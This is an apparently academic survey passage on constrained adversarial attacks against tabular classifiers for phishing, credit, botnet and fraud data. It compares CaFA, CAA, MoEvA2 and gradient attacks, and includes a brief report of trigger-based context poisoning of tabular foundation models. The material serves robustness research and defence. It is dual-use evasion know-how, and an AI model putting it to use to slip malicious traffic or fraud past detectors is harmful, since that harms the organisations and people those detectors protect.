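With CWL0, only 22% to 29% of the repaired examples still fooled the classifier. One likely reason is that CWL0 removes changes the attack doesn't need, which leaves less margin for the correction. CWL0 also makes more examples valid before the solver runs, so those that still need repair may be the harder ones. It lowered the final valid success rate on phishing and made almost no difference on the other two datasets. Its main benefit is that the attacker has to change fewer features.

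### Comparison with PGD, C-PGD and MoEvA2

These are the valid success rates on the MLPs, in percent, with the mined rules available to every attack except plain PGD:

| Attack | Phishing | Bank | Adult |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 0.3 | 4.9 | 3.5 |
| PGD, then solver | 2.3 | 14.1 | 8.5 |
| C-PGD | 3.4 | 10.9 | 25.4 |
| MoEvA2 | 43.5 | 8.8 | 20.5 |
| CaFA without CWL0 | 67.0 | 28.4 | 32.5 |
| CaFA with CWL0 | 58.5 | 27.3 | 32.4 |

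On the phishing data, the Z3 solver could make only 6.5% of PGD's examples valid, compared with 88.5% of TabPGD's. Because the solver was the same, the first stage accounts for most of CaFA's advantage over the older two-stage plan.

On TabNet, CaFA with CWL0 also beat MoEvA2, by 44.1% to 37.3% on phishing, 17.6% to 12.6% on bank customers and 43.7% to 30.7% on Adult.

However, the attacks had different limits on how much they could change each feature. PGD and C-PGD could change each one by up to 100 in steps of 1, while TabPGD's limit depended on the feature's range. Ben-Tov and colleagues chose the older attacks' settings to maximise valid success, but a step of 1 is tiny for a bank balance and enormous for a feature that can only be 0 or 1. A gradient attack with better-scaled steps might therefore do better than these results suggest.

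MoEvA2 minimised the L2 distance and made much larger changes to single features than CaFA did. In its valid adversarial examples for the MLPs, the largest change to an ordered feature averaged 20% of the feature's range on phishing, 7% on bank customers and 9% on Adult. For CaFA with CWL0, these averages were between 1% and 2%. Applying a limit of 1/30 to both attacks would therefore probably have widened CaFA's lead.

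In CaFA's phishing examples against TabNet, the largest change to a feature averaged 5% of its range, although TabPGD, the first stage, may move a feature by only 3.3%. The solver's limit evidently applies separately, so the corrected example can lie farther from the original than TabPGD allows.

MoEvA2 changed fewer features on two of the three datasets:

| Average number of features changed | Phishing (of 10) | Bank (of 11) | Adult (of 13) |
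|---|---|---|---|
| MoEvA2 | 2.0 | 2.8 | 6.0 |
| CaFA without CWL0 | 5.5 | 6.7 | 5.1 |
| CaFA with CWL0 | 3.1 | 4.1 | 3.2 |

These averages cover only the valid adversarial examples for the MLPs. Ben-Tov and colleagues write that CaFA needs to change 15% to 30% of features. That range fits the version with CWL0 before correction, but after the solver corrects the examples, the share is 25% to 37%.

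The CaFA paper also reports how long the attacks took on 500 records, attacked one at a time. Both versions of CaFA took roughly as long as plain PGD and were faster than C-PGD and MoEvA2. The solver was CaFA's main bottleneck, and CWL0 shortened this step because examples with fewer changes were easier to correct. These times don't include mining the rules, which CaFA does once in advance.

### Whether the scoring favours CaFA

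CaFA corrects its examples with the same mined rules that Ben-Tov and colleagues use to judge them. C-PGD and MoEvA2 also received those rules, but the form of the rules suits a solver much better than a penalty. An attack can satisfy a denial constraint by making any one of its comparisons false. The resulting penalty is usually not convex, and C-PGD has to sum 5,000 of them. The ranking might be different with a few exact formulas like those in the credit data, on which MoEvA2 did very well in 2021.

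The comparison is fairer in runs where no attack had access to the mined rules. On the MLPs, CaFA's first stage, TabPGD with CWL0, still led MoEvA2 on all three datasets, by 47.4% to 38.7% on phishing, 16.0% to 8.4% on bank customers and 20.4% to 18.4% on Adult. On TabNet, MoEvA2 was ahead on phishing and Adult. The first stage is therefore competitive without the rules, but CaFA needs the correction to lead consistently.

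Ben-Tov and colleagues replaced the denial constraints with Valiant's looser clauses, which let the solver make every example valid. CaFA with CWL0 then reached a valid success rate of 87.6% on phishing, and a tuned PGD followed by the same kind of correction reached 67.1%. Sheatsley and colleagues had reported 60% for both of their attacks.

These scores don't measure whether the correction made the examples more realistic. Some changes may only satisfy false rules that genuine records also break. When Ben-Tov and colleagues used CaFA's output to alter real phishing pages, correcting the examples with the mined rules worked no better than using TabPGD with CWL0 alone.

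## Combining gradient and evolutionary attacks in CAA

In their 2024 attack paper, Simonetto and colleagues combine CAPGD and MoEvA2 in the Constrained Adaptive Attack (CAA). CAA first runs CAPGD, which is fast, on every input, then runs the slower MoEvA2 only on the inputs that CAPGD failed to break. The second step helps because MoEvA2 broke networks on the botnet data, where CAPGD found no adversarial examples.

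### The cascade

CAA has five steps:

1. Set aside any input that the classifier already gets wrong.
2. Run CAPGD on the rest.
3. Keep every result that would count towards the valid success rate, and take its original off the list.
4. Run MoEvA2 on the originals still on the list and select results in the same way.
5. Return the successful examples, along with the unchanged originals of the inputs that neither attack broke.

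CAA discards any invalid example that CAPGD returns, and MoEvA2 starts from the original input, so even nearly valid examples go unused. A variant could add these to MoEvA2's initial population.

An input counts as broken if either attack breaks it, so CAA is at least as strong as the stronger of the two, apart from random variation between runs.

### When the cascade saves time

CAPGD takes little compute because it needs only about 20 gradient steps per input. MoEvA2 creates 100 new candidates in each of 100 generations, so it needs about 10,000 predictions.

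Let $c_G$ and $c_M$ be the average times that CAPGD and MoEvA2 take per input, and let $p$ be the share of attacked inputs that CAPGD breaks. Every input incurs the first cost, but only a share $1-p$ incurs the second:

$$\text{expected cost of CAA}=c_G+(1-p)\,c_M.$$

MoEvA2 alone takes time $c_M$ per input, so CAA is faster whenever $p>c_G/c_M$. In the 2024 experiments that ratio was between about 1% and 9%, so CAPGD didn't have to succeed often for CAA to save time. If CAPGD never succeeds, CAA takes $c_G$ longer on every input.

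The published figures allow a check of this formula, since $p$ equals one minus CAPGD's robust accuracy divided by the clean accuracy. Times are in seconds:

| Dataset and network | $p$ | CAPGD | MoEvA2 | CAA by the formula | CAA as measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LCLD, RLN | 99.7% | 1 | 50 | 1 | 10 |
| URL, TabTransformer | 88.4% | 1 | 75 | 10 | 17 |
| WiDS, TabNet | 87.2% | 5 | 77 | 15 | 25 |
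| LCLD, TabTransformer | 61.0% | 5 | 124 | 53 | 83 |
| URL, STG | 22.2% | 2 | 90 | 72 | 73 |
| CTU-13, TabNet | 0% | 7 | 157 | 164 | 182 |

The claim that CAA is up to five times faster than MoEvA2 comes from the top row. In the bottom row, CAPGD produced no successful attacks on the botnet data, so CAA was 8% to 16% slower than MoEvA2 for all five networks. Simonetto and colleagues put the overhead below 14%, which is slightly too low for TabNet.

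The formula gets the pattern right but underestimates the times. For RLN on credit data, it predicts a more than 40-fold speed-up. MoEvA2 may take a while to start, however few inputs remain, and a fixed startup time of about ten seconds would explain most of the gap in the first three rows. This delay would matter less in a test with more inputs. It doesn't explain the 30-second gap for TabTransformer on credit data or the extra 18 seconds in the last row.

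The order of the attacks also affects the running time. If MoEvA2 breaks a share $q$ of the inputs, running it first takes time $c_M+(1-q)c_G$. CAPGD should go first if it breaks more inputs per second, that is, if $p/c_G>q/c_M$. This condition holds for every network outside the botnet data. On the botnet data, a tester could try CAPGD on a small sample and drop it if it breaks none of the inputs.

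### Results on 20 combinations of dataset and network

Simonetto and colleagues compared CAA with its two parts and with BF*, an attack from earlier work by Kulynych, Kireev and colleagues. BF* treats possible records as points in a graph, where each link is a change to a feature, and explores the most promising points first. These are some of the robust accuracies in percent, with an L2 budget of 0.5:

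| Dataset and network | No attack | CAPGD | MoEvA2 | BF* | CAA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| URL, TabTransformer | 93.6 | 10.9 | 18.2 | 93.2 | 8.9 |
| URL, STG | 93.3 | 72.6 | 58.2 | 93.2 | 58.0 |
| LCLD, TabTransformer | 69.5 | 27.1 | 10.7 | 61.1 | 7.9 |
| LCLD, VIME | 67.0 | 2.6 | 24.1 | 52.6 | 2.4 |
| LCLD, STG | 66.4 | 55.5 | 55.4 | 53.0 | 53.6 |
| CTU-13, VIME | 95.1 | 95.1 | 40.8 | 95.1 | 40.8 |
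| CTU-13, TabNet | 96.1 | 96.1 | 0.0 | 13.0 | 0.0 |
| WiDS, TabNet | 79.7 | 10.2 | 13.9 | 73.1 | 5.3 |

CAA produced the lowest robust accuracy in 14 of the 20 combinations, tied with MoEvA2 on all five botnet networks and lost once to BF*. The paper's abstract reports 17 wins, apparently including the three botnet ties in which CAA had some success. Some of the wins are too small to mean much, such as the 0.2-point margin for STG on phishing addresses.

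At these settings, CAPGD beat MoEvA2 in ten combinations, including all five on intensive-care data. MoEvA2 did better in eight, and neither attack succeeded in the other two. Simonetto and colleagues say gradient attacks need less computation than search attacks but are less successful, and these results only partly support the claim about success.

They also pooled five runs and counted which inputs each attack could break. CAPGD broke 477 inputs that neither other attack broke, compared with 953 for MoEvA2 and five for BF*. Counting inputs that BF* also broke, the overlaps in their diagram imply that MoEvA2 broke 1,310 inputs that CAPGD missed, adding about 19% to CAPGD's total of 6,732. Those 1,310 include every success on the botnet data. CAPGD broke 480 inputs that MoEvA2 missed, adding about 6% to MoEvA2's total. Running CAPGD first therefore makes the combined attack somewhat stronger,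 but its main benefit is speed.

BF* was the strongest attack against STG on the credit data, by 0.6 points, but it took 191 seconds to CAA's 57. Elsewhere it was usually far weaker and sometimes extremely slow. Against TabNet on intensive-care data, it ran for almost three hours, while CAA took 25 seconds. Its one striking result is the 13.0% for TabNet on botnet data. BF* doesn't support relationships between features, so it may have succeeded there by changing too few features to affect most of the 360 constraints. Simonetto and colleagues left it out of CAA because five more inputs didn't justify the extra time.

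### How the attack budget changes the result

The botnet networks looked the most robust in these tests, so Simonetto and colleagues gave the attack more resources against them. They separately varied the perturbation budget $\varepsilon$, the number of CAPGD iterations and the number of MoEvA2 generations.

Raising CAPGD's iterations from 5 to 100 changed nothing for any of the five networks. Raising $\varepsilon$ from 0.25 to 5 had little effect on three of them, but lowered VIME from 56.1% to 34.0% and TabTransformer from 95.3% to 86.5%. The number of generations had a much larger effect. These are the robust accuracies in percent at $\varepsilon=0.5$:

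| Network | No attack | 50 generations | 100 | 200 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLN | 97.8 | 95.8 | 94.0 | 24.1 | 0.0 |
| VIME | 95.1 | 76.0 | 40.8 | 6.0 | 0.2 |
| TabNet | 96.1 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| STG | 95.3 | 95.3 | 95.3 | 95.3 | 95.3 |
| TabTransformer | 95.3 | 95.3 | 95.3 | 95.3 | 95.1 |

At the default 100 generations, RLN seems to resist almost every attack and to be far more robust than VIME. With 200 generations, its robust accuracy is 24.1%, and with 1,000 neither network has any robustness left. A single robust accuracy is therefore hard to interpret without the search budget, which can even affect how two models rank.

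Checking whether robust accuracy has levelled off helps, but the check can mislead. RLN's robust accuracy fell by only 1.8 points between 50 and 100 generations, which a tester could easily have mistaken for a plateau. Increasing the number of generations tenfold is a safer check than doubling it.

STG and TabTransformer held up at 1,000 generations, which is better evidence of robustness than RLN's 94.0%. But the experiment didn't combine a long search with a large $\varepsilon$. TabTransformer lost almost nine points at $\varepsilon=5$ with only 100 generations, so it might lose more with both.

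A bigger budget can also make the attack worse. On credit data, TabTransformer's robust accuracy rose from 7.9% at 100 generations to 10.5% at 1,000. Simonetto and colleagues think MoEvA2 discarded successful candidates as the search went on. With a population ten times as large, its success rate consistently rose with more generations, but the run took 3.4 times as long. STG's robust accuracy on credit data also rose, from 38.5% at $\varepsilon=1$ to 48.9% at $\varepsilon=5$. True robust accuracy can't rise with $\varepsilon$, because every example within a distance of 1 is also within a distance of 5, so the attack must have missed adversarial examples for at least 10% of the inputs at $\varepsilon=5$.

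Attacks on random forests can also miss adversarial examples. On credit data, attacking a forest directly with MoEvA2 left its robust accuracy at 22.3%, while examples that CAA had made for a neural network lowered it to 5.3% with the most effective of five source networks. Each result is only an upper bound, so a tester should count an input as broken if any valid example within the budget broke it, whatever the settings or source model.

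### Attacks on tabular foundation models

Since 2025, researchers have also attacked tabular foundation models. These are large neural networks that learn from many synthetic tables in advance. To use one, a bank supplies labelled rows as context along with the new row, and the model predicts the new label without any further training. *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* tested CAA on two of them, TabPFNv2 and TabICL. The attacker knows the model's weights and the context but can change only the new row. Each cell gives the accuracy without an attack, then the robust accuracy against CAPGD and CAA, in percent:

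| Model | LCLD | URL | WiDS |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFNv2 | 59.7 / 22.4 / 9.0 | 97.1 / 47.6 / 25.2 | 70.7 / 49.2 / 30.8 |
| TabICL | 59.6 / 18.5 / 10.2 | 96.7 / 82.9 / 20.2 | 75.5 / 38.2 / 30.5 |
| STG | 66.0 / 56.1 / 52.6 | 93.3 / 71.5 / 56.9 | 77.6 / 64.2 / 63.6 |
| TabNet | 67.5 / 7.3 / 0.3 | 93.4 / 17.9 / 9.1 | 79.7 / 7.9 / 5.5 |
| XGBoost | 67.9 / – / 10.3 | 97.4 / – / 16.3 | 80.4 / – / 35.7 |

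XGBoost is a widely used model built from decision trees, so CAPGD can't attack it.

The two foundation models look about as fragile as an ordinary tabular model, although the study concludes that foundation models are significantly more vulnerable than specialised ones. They were less robust than STG, the most robust network on all three datasets, but more robust than TabNet on all three and more robust than XGBoost on phishing addresses.

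TabICL's result on phishing addresses shows the value of the second stage. CAPGD alone left the model's robust accuracy at 82.9%, and adding the evolutionary search, MoEvA2, lowered it to 20.2%. Increasing the number of generations from 50 to 200 more than halved robust accuracy on phishing addresses for both models. A complete attack took about an hour on a GPU, and MoEvA2 accounted for over 90% of the computation.

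An attacker can sometimes avoid attacking a model directly by using examples made for another model. On credit data, examples made for a VIME network left TabPFNv2 at 9.9% and TabICL at 8.8%, about as low as direct attacks did. But this doesn't always work, and VIME's examples for phishing addresses left TabPFNv2 at 90.0%.

The study omits the botnet data, the hardest test for CAPGD, because the models accept at most 500 features. It also omits CaFA, on the grounds that the tool that mines CaFA's rules can't handle so many constraints. But CaFA's solver could in principle use the hand-written rules instead, so a direct comparison with CAA should be possible.

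### Benchmarks from other groups

Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy, who designed CAA, also worked on the foundation-model study, so the study isn't an independent test of the attack. Other groups have since published benchmarks, but the three described here use different attacks.

*TabAttackBench* (He, Ouyang and colleagues, 2025) tests five attacks from image research, including PGD and Carlini-Wagner, against four models on 11 datasets. It measures success rates and how noticeable the changes are, for example by counting altered features and checking whether the new record is a statistical outlier. On data about incomes and criminal reoffending, attacks with an L∞ budget succeeded more often than those that minimise the L2 distance. Two transformer networks, one of them TabTransformer, needed larger perturbations than simpler models before they failed.

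These attacks don't enforce relationships between features, and the success rate counts misclassified examples whether or not they satisfy those relationships. The apparent advantage of transformers may not carry over to constrained attacks. In the CAA experiments, TabTransformer was the weakest of the five networks on phishing addresses.

In *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models*, Nassiri, Challa and colleagues (2026) tested TabICL, XGBoost and a newer model, TabPFN-2.5, on two network traffic datasets. They trained a small neural network to imitate each model's output probabilities, attacked it with a simpler method related to CAPGD, and ran the altered rows through the real model. For comparison, they also added random noise of the same maximum size to the original rows. If noise changes nearly as many labels as the attack does, the changes are mostly due to the model's instability. In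 most settings, the attack changed more labels than noise did.

This control would be a useful addition to constrained benchmarks. But Nassiri and colleagues let the attacker change every feature and enforced no relationships between features, and they acknowledge that the altered rows may not correspond to real traffic.

Their study also covers an attacker who can tamper with the context, which the CAA experiments rule out. They planted ten mislabelled rows with a trigger pattern among 2,000, and TabPFN-2.5 then labelled 96% of malicious rows carrying the trigger as benign. TabICL mislabelled almost all of them. *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) tried milder kinds of poisoning and feature transformations on 49 datasets. TabPFN's average score fell from 0.854 to 0.756 in the worst case. It stayed above XGBoost's throughout, although its lead in the worst case could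 be due to chance. These averages don't measure robustness to CAA, which searches for a separate perturbation for each row.

MoEvA2 has more independent support than CAA as a whole, because Ben-Tov et al. and Nishad et al. both ran it on their own models and found that it produced many valid examples.

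## What constraint compliance costs the attack

Every feasible adversarial example is also an ordinary adversarial example, because the valid records within a distance $\varepsilon$ of an input are a subset of all the vectors within $\varepsilon$. Domain constraints can therefore never help the best possible attack. But researchers can only measure the attacks they have, and when a constrained attack fails, either no valid example exists or the attack didn't find it.

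Let $U$ be the share of inputs that have an adversarial example within the budget and $F$ the share that have a feasible one, so $F\le U$. An unconstrained attack succeeds on some share $u\le U$, and a constrained attack on some share $f\le F$. The measured gap between them is

$$u-f=(U-F)+(F-f)-(U-u).$$

Here $U-F$ is the true effect of the constraints, $F-f$ is what the constrained attack missed, and $U-u$ is what the unconstrained attack missed. The gap can be negative. On the credit network, for example, unconstrained PGD fooled the classifier far less often than MoEvA2, which satisfied the constraints. Only a poor unconstrained search can explain this result.

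An attack can give an upper bound on the true cost of the constraints. Since $U$ is at most 1, the cost is at most $1-f$. But a failed attack can't prove that the constraints have any cost, because that requires ruling out every feasible example, which is practical only when the attacker has few options. *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness* (Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso, 2022) models a payment fraudster who can change only the card type, email domain and device type. A program could try every combination of those three features, but not of the 432 mutable features in the botnet data.

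### One rule and two classifiers

Suppose a monitor uses two methods to count the packets a computer sends, and the two counts, $a$ and $b$, must be equal. Both counts are 50 in the original traffic, and the attacker may change each by at most 10. Classifier A labels traffic benign when $a-b\ge 10$, and classifier B does so when $3a-b\ge 110$.

| | Original: $a=50$, $b=50$ | Breaks the rule: $a=60$, $b=40$ | Obeys the rule: $a=60$, $b=60$ |
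|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier A | Malicious | Benign | Malicious |
| Classifier B | Malicious | Benign | Benign |

Raising $a$ and lowering $b$ both help the attack against either classifier, so PGD ends at (60, 40). The nearest valid point is (50, 50), so correcting the example restores the original. A tester who runs PGD and then corrects the result would conclude that the rule protects both models.

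This is true of classifier A, where no attack can succeed because $a-b$ is zero in any valid record. It is not true of classifier B, which any pair of equal counts from 55 to 60 will fool. A search that changes one count at a time and accepts only valid records also misses these examples because it can never leave (50, 50), but a search that raises both counts together finds them immediately.

### Do constraints make a model robust?

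Sheatsley and colleagues concluded in 2021 that constrained domains are inherently more robust than unconstrained ones such as images. They learned the constraints with Valiant's algorithm and found that up to 82% of PGD's examples violated them. On the phishing data, correcting the examples to satisfy these constraints restored 34% of the model's accuracy, even though the model had no training to resist attacks.

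The 82% reflects PGD more than the domains. When Ben-Tov and colleagues learned the same kind of rules for the phishing data, only 3.3% of the examples from a tuned PGD satisfied them before correction, compared with 77.7% of those from CaFA's first stage, which also had no access to the rules.

Failed repairs may also explain the restored accuracy, because phishing examples that the solver could not repair counted as correctly classified. According to Ben-Tov and colleagues' summary of the 2021 results, 60% of the examples satisfied the rules after correction, and 60% both satisfied them and fooled the classifier. If that is accurate, every repaired example still fooled the classifier, and the model's remaining accuracy came entirely from failed repairs.

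The NSL-KDD intrusion-detection results are a clearer sign that the attack misses feasible examples. Each iteration lets PGD move a continuous feature another 0.01, so a longer run has a larger budget and at least as many feasible examples within reach. Yet Sheatsley and colleagues found that the model's accuracy rose when PGD ran for many iterations, because the solver could repair fewer of the resulting examples. The rules had not changed, so the extra accuracy can't be protection they provide.

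CaFA reached a valid success rate of 87.6% on the phishing data under Valiant's rules, compared with at most 60% in the earlier study. Ben-Tov and colleagues take this as evidence against the belief that such rules markedly harm attacks. Their result implies that, on that network and with the changes CaFA may make, the rules can lower the best attack's success rate by at most 12.4 percentage points.

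The improvement over 60% is harder to interpret because the two groups trained their own networks, and CaFA's correction could alter up to half of the features instead of a fifth. Ben-Tov and colleagues also wrote their own version of the PGD attack, since Sheatsley and colleagues had not published their code. After correction, 89.4% of this version's examples satisfied the rules but only 32.4% also fooled the classifier, compared with 60% on both measures for the original. The ceiling of 12.4 points is the more useful finding because it doesn't depend on this comparison.

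But that result applies only to very loose rules. Valiant's rules had a soundness of only 7.9% on the bank data, and rules that reject so little can't lower an attack's success rate much. CaFA succeeded less often under the stricter denial constraints, so the upper bounds on the loss in success rate rise to 33.0 points on phishing and 71.6 on bank customers. The actual loss could be anywhere below these bounds.

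Sheatsley and colleagues' results under loose rules don't represent the worst-case attacker if the search is weak. Their experiments establish that ordinary PGD produces many examples that a validity check would catch, but not that few valid examples exist, which robustness requires. CaFA shows that many exist under loose rules but doesn't settle whether many exist under strict ones.

### What blocks the attacks on botnet traffic

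The attacks differ most on the botnet dataset, CTU-13, where C-PGD and CAPGD found no valid adversarial examples, while FENCE and MoEvA2 succeeded on nearly every input against some networks. The attacks were not all tested under the same conditions, so the fairest comparison is between those that Simonetto and colleagues ran on a single network in 2021. That network had hidden layers of 64, 64 and 32 neurons and took features between 0 and 1, and the attacks had an L2 budget of 4.

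| Attack | Satisfies the constraints | Misclassified | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| C-PGD | 0% | 17.57% | 0% |
| MoEvA2 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

MoEvA2 found a feasible adversarial example for every input, so the constraints do not lower the achievable success rate on this network. The gradient attacks found none, and the penalties in C-PGD reduced its misclassification rate by more than 82 points without producing a single valid record. The 100-point gap between MoEvA2 and the gradient attacks is therefore due entirely to the search method.

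The size of the budget doesn't explain C-PGD's failure either. Simonetto and colleagues varied it from 0.5 to 8 and reported similar results for both attacks at every value.

The search method also explains CAPGD's failure in 2024 on at least some networks, such as TabNet, which MoEvA2 broke completely under the same rules and budget. STG and TabTransformer withstood both attacks, and nobody knows whether the rules, the networks or the searches are responsible.

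FENCE's 99% success rate is harder to compare with these figures because Chernikova and Oprea attacked a larger network, with layers of 256, 128 and 64 neurons, and the distances are clearly on different scales. The inputs may be nearly the same, since Chernikova and Oprea had 407 malicious test examples and the 2021 paper's figures of 55,000 test examples and 0.74% botnet traffic imply the same number.

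FENCE's budget of 16 isn't simply four times MoEvA2's budget of 4, because FENCE's features must have a wider scale than 0 to 1. The features cover 17 ports and a group for all others, which gives 24 mutable features per group. If each feature stayed between 0 and 1, changing one group could move an input by at most $\sqrt{24}$, or about 4.9, and changing three groups by about 8.5. A budget of 10 would then be no tighter than one of 14 for such changes. Yet FENCE altered up to three groups on average at smaller budgets and only one above 12.

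FENCE's constraints also differ. Chernikova and Oprea did not test their results against the 360 rules that Simonetto and colleagues later wrote down, so FENCE doesn't prove that a gradient attack can satisfy all of them. It does show that gradients can guide a successful attack on this kind of data when formulas set the dependent features.

In 2021, Simonetto and colleagues attributed C-PGD's failure to conflicts between the gradients of its 360 penalty terms. Later tests of CAPGD suggest a simpler obstacle, since CAPGD failed even when the only constraint was one equation involving 90 features.

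The main obstacle on the networks that MoEvA2 broke is therefore the general-purpose gradient method. Its steps move many features at once, which tends to violate the rules, but the rules still leave plenty of valid examples for other searches to find. FENCE avoids the problem by choosing one port and recomputing its statistics together, much like raising both packet counts at once. This may also explain why FENCE can stay within its rules throughout the search, while Sheatsley and colleagues found that enforcing theirs at every step sometimes trapped the attack near its starting point.

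Kireev and colleagues deliberately avoided features that depend on one another, and their attack changes one feature at a time. On the fraud data, keeping 100 candidates at each step instead of one left the success rate unchanged to the nearest percentage point. On botnet traffic, where features do depend on one another, MoEvA2 needed a long search before it succeeded. This is only weak evidence that dependencies make the search hard, because the data and attacks also differ in other ways.

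### Norms, scaling and tolerance

Even with a perfect search, the cost of a rule depends on how the tester measures distance. For classifier B, one can calculate the smallest successful change exactly. The figures below ignore the fact that packet counts are whole numbers:

| Norm | Smallest change without the rule | Smallest change with the rule |
|---|---|---|
| L∞ (largest change) | 2.5 | 5 |
| L2 (Euclidean distance) | 3.16 | 7.07 |
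| L0 (features changed) | 1 | 2 |

The rule stops every attack at an L∞ budget of 4 and none at a budget of 6. A claim that constraints make a model more robust therefore means little unless it specifies the budget. Simonetto and colleagues point out that a large enough budget lets an attack turn any input into a genuine member of the other class. At that budget, the rules must stop reducing the attack's success, unless reaching the other class requires changing features that the attacker can't change.

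An attack's success rate can plateau because its search has reached its limit, even when the constraints still allow many more adversarial examples. This happened to C-PGD on the credit data, where it stopped improving at a budget of 0.1, with a valid success rate about a tenth of MoEvA2's.

Rescaling a feature has a similar effect to changing the norm. Suppose the tester rescales $b$ so that a change of 10 packets counts as 1, and leaves $a$ as it was. Without the rule, the smallest successful L∞ change falls from 2.5 to 0.77, because changes to $b$ count for less. With the rule it stays at 5, because $a$ must still rise by 5. The rule therefore multiplies the distance by 6.5 instead of 2, although the traffic and the classifier are the same.

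Researchers disagree about which norm suits tabular data. Simonetto and colleagues used L2 because their data mixes continuous and binary features. Sheatsley and colleagues prefer L0 for data other than images. They argue that distances across unlike features have no clear meaning, and that which features an attacker controls matters more than how far each one moves. CaFA combines a rescaled L∞ limit with L0.

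The choice of distance norm also affects measured success. Ben-Tov and colleagues ran MoEvA2 with an L2 limit because it produced more valid adversarial examples than the L∞ version. Keeping L0 small also helps satisfy the constraints, but an attack that changes one feature in an equation must change at least one other, because changing one alone always breaks the equation, however small the change.

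A checker also needs a rule for how exactly an equation must hold. In the 2021 experiments, an example succeeded only if its total penalty was exactly zero, and the paper states no tolerance for equations. Taken literally, this requirement can reject genuine records. For the loan of 10,000 in the earlier example, the exact instalment is 332.1431, so a bank that records 332.14 is off by about a third of a cent.

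A tolerance of half a cent would accept the bank's record and still give an attacker almost no freedom. With a tolerance of 5%, even an attack that ignores the formula completely would count as valid, because raising that loan to 10,500 without changing the instalment leaves an error of less than 5%. Classifier A is safe only while the two packet counts must match closely. With a tolerance of 10 packets, counts of 60 and 50 would pass the check and fool the classifier.

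The tolerance used to check constraints can also change how attacks rank, because a strict check rejects a gradient attack's example that misses an equation by a tiny amount, but not an evolutionary attack's example that changes none of the features in that equation.

### Budgets in money

Kireev and colleagues argue that distance is the wrong thing to limit in the first place. They ask whether anyone would notice a transaction of \$201 instead of \$200, or a switch from an Android phone to an iPhone, and conclude that the question has no clear answer and may not matter. What an attacker cares about is the price of the change. They therefore replace the norm with a cost function:

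$$\text{find } x'\in\mathcal{F}\ \text{ with }\ H(x')\neq y\ \text{ and }\ c(x,x')\le\varepsilon,$$

where $\mathcal{F}$ is the set of feasible records that the attacker can reach and $\varepsilon$ is now an amount of money. The function can price changes between categories, and raising a feature can cost more than lowering it.

They also let the budget depend on what the attacker stands to gain. If a successful attack brings in $g(x)$ and the attacker wants a profit of at least $\tau$, the condition becomes

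$$g(x)-c(x,x')\ge\tau,\qquad\text{or}\qquad c(x,x')\le g(x)-\tau.$$

Each input therefore has its own budget, and this can change what a rule seems to achieve. Take two fraudulent transactions, worth \$200 and \$2,000, and a fraudster who wants at least \$50 from each. Suppose that changing the device costs \$120 and is enough to fool the classifier. A new rule then requires the email domain to match the device, which costs another \$60:

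| Transaction | Profit without the rule | Profit with the rule |
|---|---|---|
| \$200 | \$80 | \$20, too little to bother |
| \$2,000 | \$1,880 | \$1,820 |

The rule halves the attack's success rate but cuts the fraudster's total profit by only 7%, from \$1,960 to \$1,820. A bank that looked only at success rates would greatly overestimate the rule's value.

The attacker's costs are hard to estimate. Kireev and colleagues note that a defender needs only a lower bound on them, since a model that resists an attack when it is cheap also resists it when it costs more. But the defender must still estimate that bound for every feature. Ben-Tov and colleagues object that this requires domain knowledge, and CaFA instead uses the size and number of the changes, which can be computed automatically.

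Dependent features cause a further problem, because adding up costs by feature counts changes that the attacker does not make separately. The attack of Kireev and colleagues assumes that every changed feature has a positive cost and sums these costs, but their experiments avoid the problem by treating the mutable features as independent. A borrower who asks for a larger loan does only one thing, and the bank then calculates the new instalment. A sum of costs would count both changes, and so do norms. In the earlier CAPGD example, raising the loan used the whole L2 budget of 0.5, and updating the instalment took the distance to 0.67. Part of the apparent cost of compliance therefore comes from a change that takes the attacker no extra effort.

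Assigning costs to actions instead of features would avoid this double counting. In the FENCE example, the attacker would be charged once for sending 12 connections, no matter how many totals and maximums change as a result. The cost of an action can still depend on what is for sale. Chernikova and Oprea assume that an attacker who wants an older domain has to register one and wait, whereas Kireev and colleagues assume that an attacker can buy an older Twitter account.

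## From feasible feature vectors to real traffic and web pages

Most of the attacks described so far output a vector of feature values. A real attacker has to send packets, edit a web page or rewrite a program, and the defender's software then computes the features from the result. A vector that satisfies every stated constraint is still harmless if the attacker can't produce an object with those features.

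How often this happens depends on the feature mapping $\varphi$. For a loan form, $\varphi$ mostly copies what the applicant wrote. For network traffic, it condenses many connections into totals, minimums and maximums, which are much harder to turn back into real traffic.

### Why a valid vector may have no usable object

*Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2019) calls this the inverse feature-mapping problem. In domains such as software, $\varphi$ has no inverse, so a feature vector doesn't determine an object. The mapping also isn't differentiable, so a gradient can show which features to change but not how to edit the object. Images are easier because the gradient shows how to change the pixels themselves.

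Botnet traffic illustrates the problem. Suppose a port has three connections, of 67, 707 and 20,768 bytes, and the attacker can open new connections but can't alter existing ones. An attack proposes this vector:

| Feature | Original | Proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Connections | 3 | 4 |
| Total bytes | 21,542 | 26,542 |
| Minimum | 67 | 67 |
| Maximum | 20,768 | 22,000 |

The statistics are in the right order, and no count or total has fallen. Some real traffic has these features, for example connections of 67, 2,000, 2,475 and 22,000 bytes. But this attacker can't produce them, because the one added connection carries the 5,000 extra bytes, so the maximum stays at 20,768.

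A rule could exclude this vector, but someone would have to think of it, and it would have to relate all the changes to one another and to the original traffic. People could also easily miss the simpler rule that new connections can lower the minimum on a busy port but never raise it.

Even when an attacker knows how to change a feature, other features may change too. Pierazzi and colleagues give the example of adding an API call, which runs a function from the operating system or a library. The program then also needs valid parameters for the call and any code that the call depends on. If $z$ is the original object, $T$ the sequence of edits and $x+\delta$ the vector that the attacker wanted, the result is

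$$\varphi(T(z))=x+\delta+\eta,$$

where $\eta$ contains the side effects. These don't follow the gradient, so they can help or hurt the attack. The same inserted code can have different side effects in two programs, which makes $\eta$ hard to predict.

Side effects are riskier for attacks that stop as soon as the label changes, as CaFA's first stage does. The resulting example may lie just past the decision boundary, where a small $\eta$ can change the label back. An attack that continues until the model misclassifies the example with higher confidence can tolerate larger side effects, but it usually has to change the input more.

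### Four conditions for an attack on real objects

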